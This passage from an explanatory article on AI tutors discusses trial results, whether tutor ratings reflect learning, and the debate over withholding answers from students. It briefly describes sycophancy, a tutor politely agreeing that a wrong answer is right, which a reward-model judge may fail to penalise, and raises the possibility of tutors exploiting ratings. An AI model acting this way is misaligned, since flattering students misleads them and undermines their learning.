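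High ratings didn't guarantee better results with human students either. In the GRE trial, some models rated poorly for lesson plans, practice problems and conversation still produced gains similar to human tutors'. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies helped, because students in the quantitative section who got faster replies sent more messages, and those who sent more messages got more practice problems right. These models hadn't been trained on the ratings, so the result shows that ratings can fail to reflect what helps students, but it doesn't show that a tutor has learned to exploit them.

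The marking in Kasneci and Kasneci's study suggests how sycophancy could survive this kind of training. A judge that never detects GPT-5.2 politely giving in would not penalise a tutor for doing the same. The reward-trained tutors of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and Macina and colleagues have so far been tested only on simulated students and recorded conversations, so we don't know whether people would learn more from them.

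### The argument over withholding answers

In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven called the choice of how much help to give the assistance dilemma. A tutor has to give enough help to keep the student from getting stuck while still leaving the student some of the work. The Turkish results are the best reason to withhold answers, especially because students couldn't tell that they were learning less. Students who think the answers are helping won't ask the tutor to stop giving them.

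But withholding help has drawbacks. Delayed help slightly hurt most students in the algebra trial, and a full solution can serve a beginner as a worked example. A tutor that answers every question with another question could also frustrate students and lead them to game the system, which the approach is supposed to prevent. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that blunt correction can put some learners off, but reply that a tutor can be gentle without agreeing that a wrong answer is right.

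Autonomy matters too, particularly for adults. A student who wants to check finished work, or who needs one result to practise something else, has a good reason to ask for only the answer. The tutor can't tell the reason from "What is the answer?", but it can ask. Students may lie, but one determined to do so could probably get the answer elsewhere.

The most practical objection to a strict refusal is that students may get the answer elsewhere. In Turkey, staff made sure that students opened no other website in class, so those with the guarded tutor couldn't switch to a plain chatbot. At home, a student who is refused may just open another tab and get the answer without having to attempt a first step. The guarded tutor would therefore probably protect students less at home than it did in class.

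A reasonable compromise is to show the full solution only after the student has made a real attempt. The tutor could start by asking for one step and give a more specific hint if the student is stuck. After showing the solution, it could set a new problem, such as 5(x + 2) = 40, for the student to solve without help. If the student only copied the first solution, the new problem will quickly show it. None of the trials above compared this approach with a tutor that never gives the solution, so a school that tries it should check the results with a delayed, unaided test.

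Schools can also give students less reason to seek only the answer. If practice earns no marks and the unaided test does, copying x = 5 from a chatbot during practice saves the student time but doesn't improve their grade.
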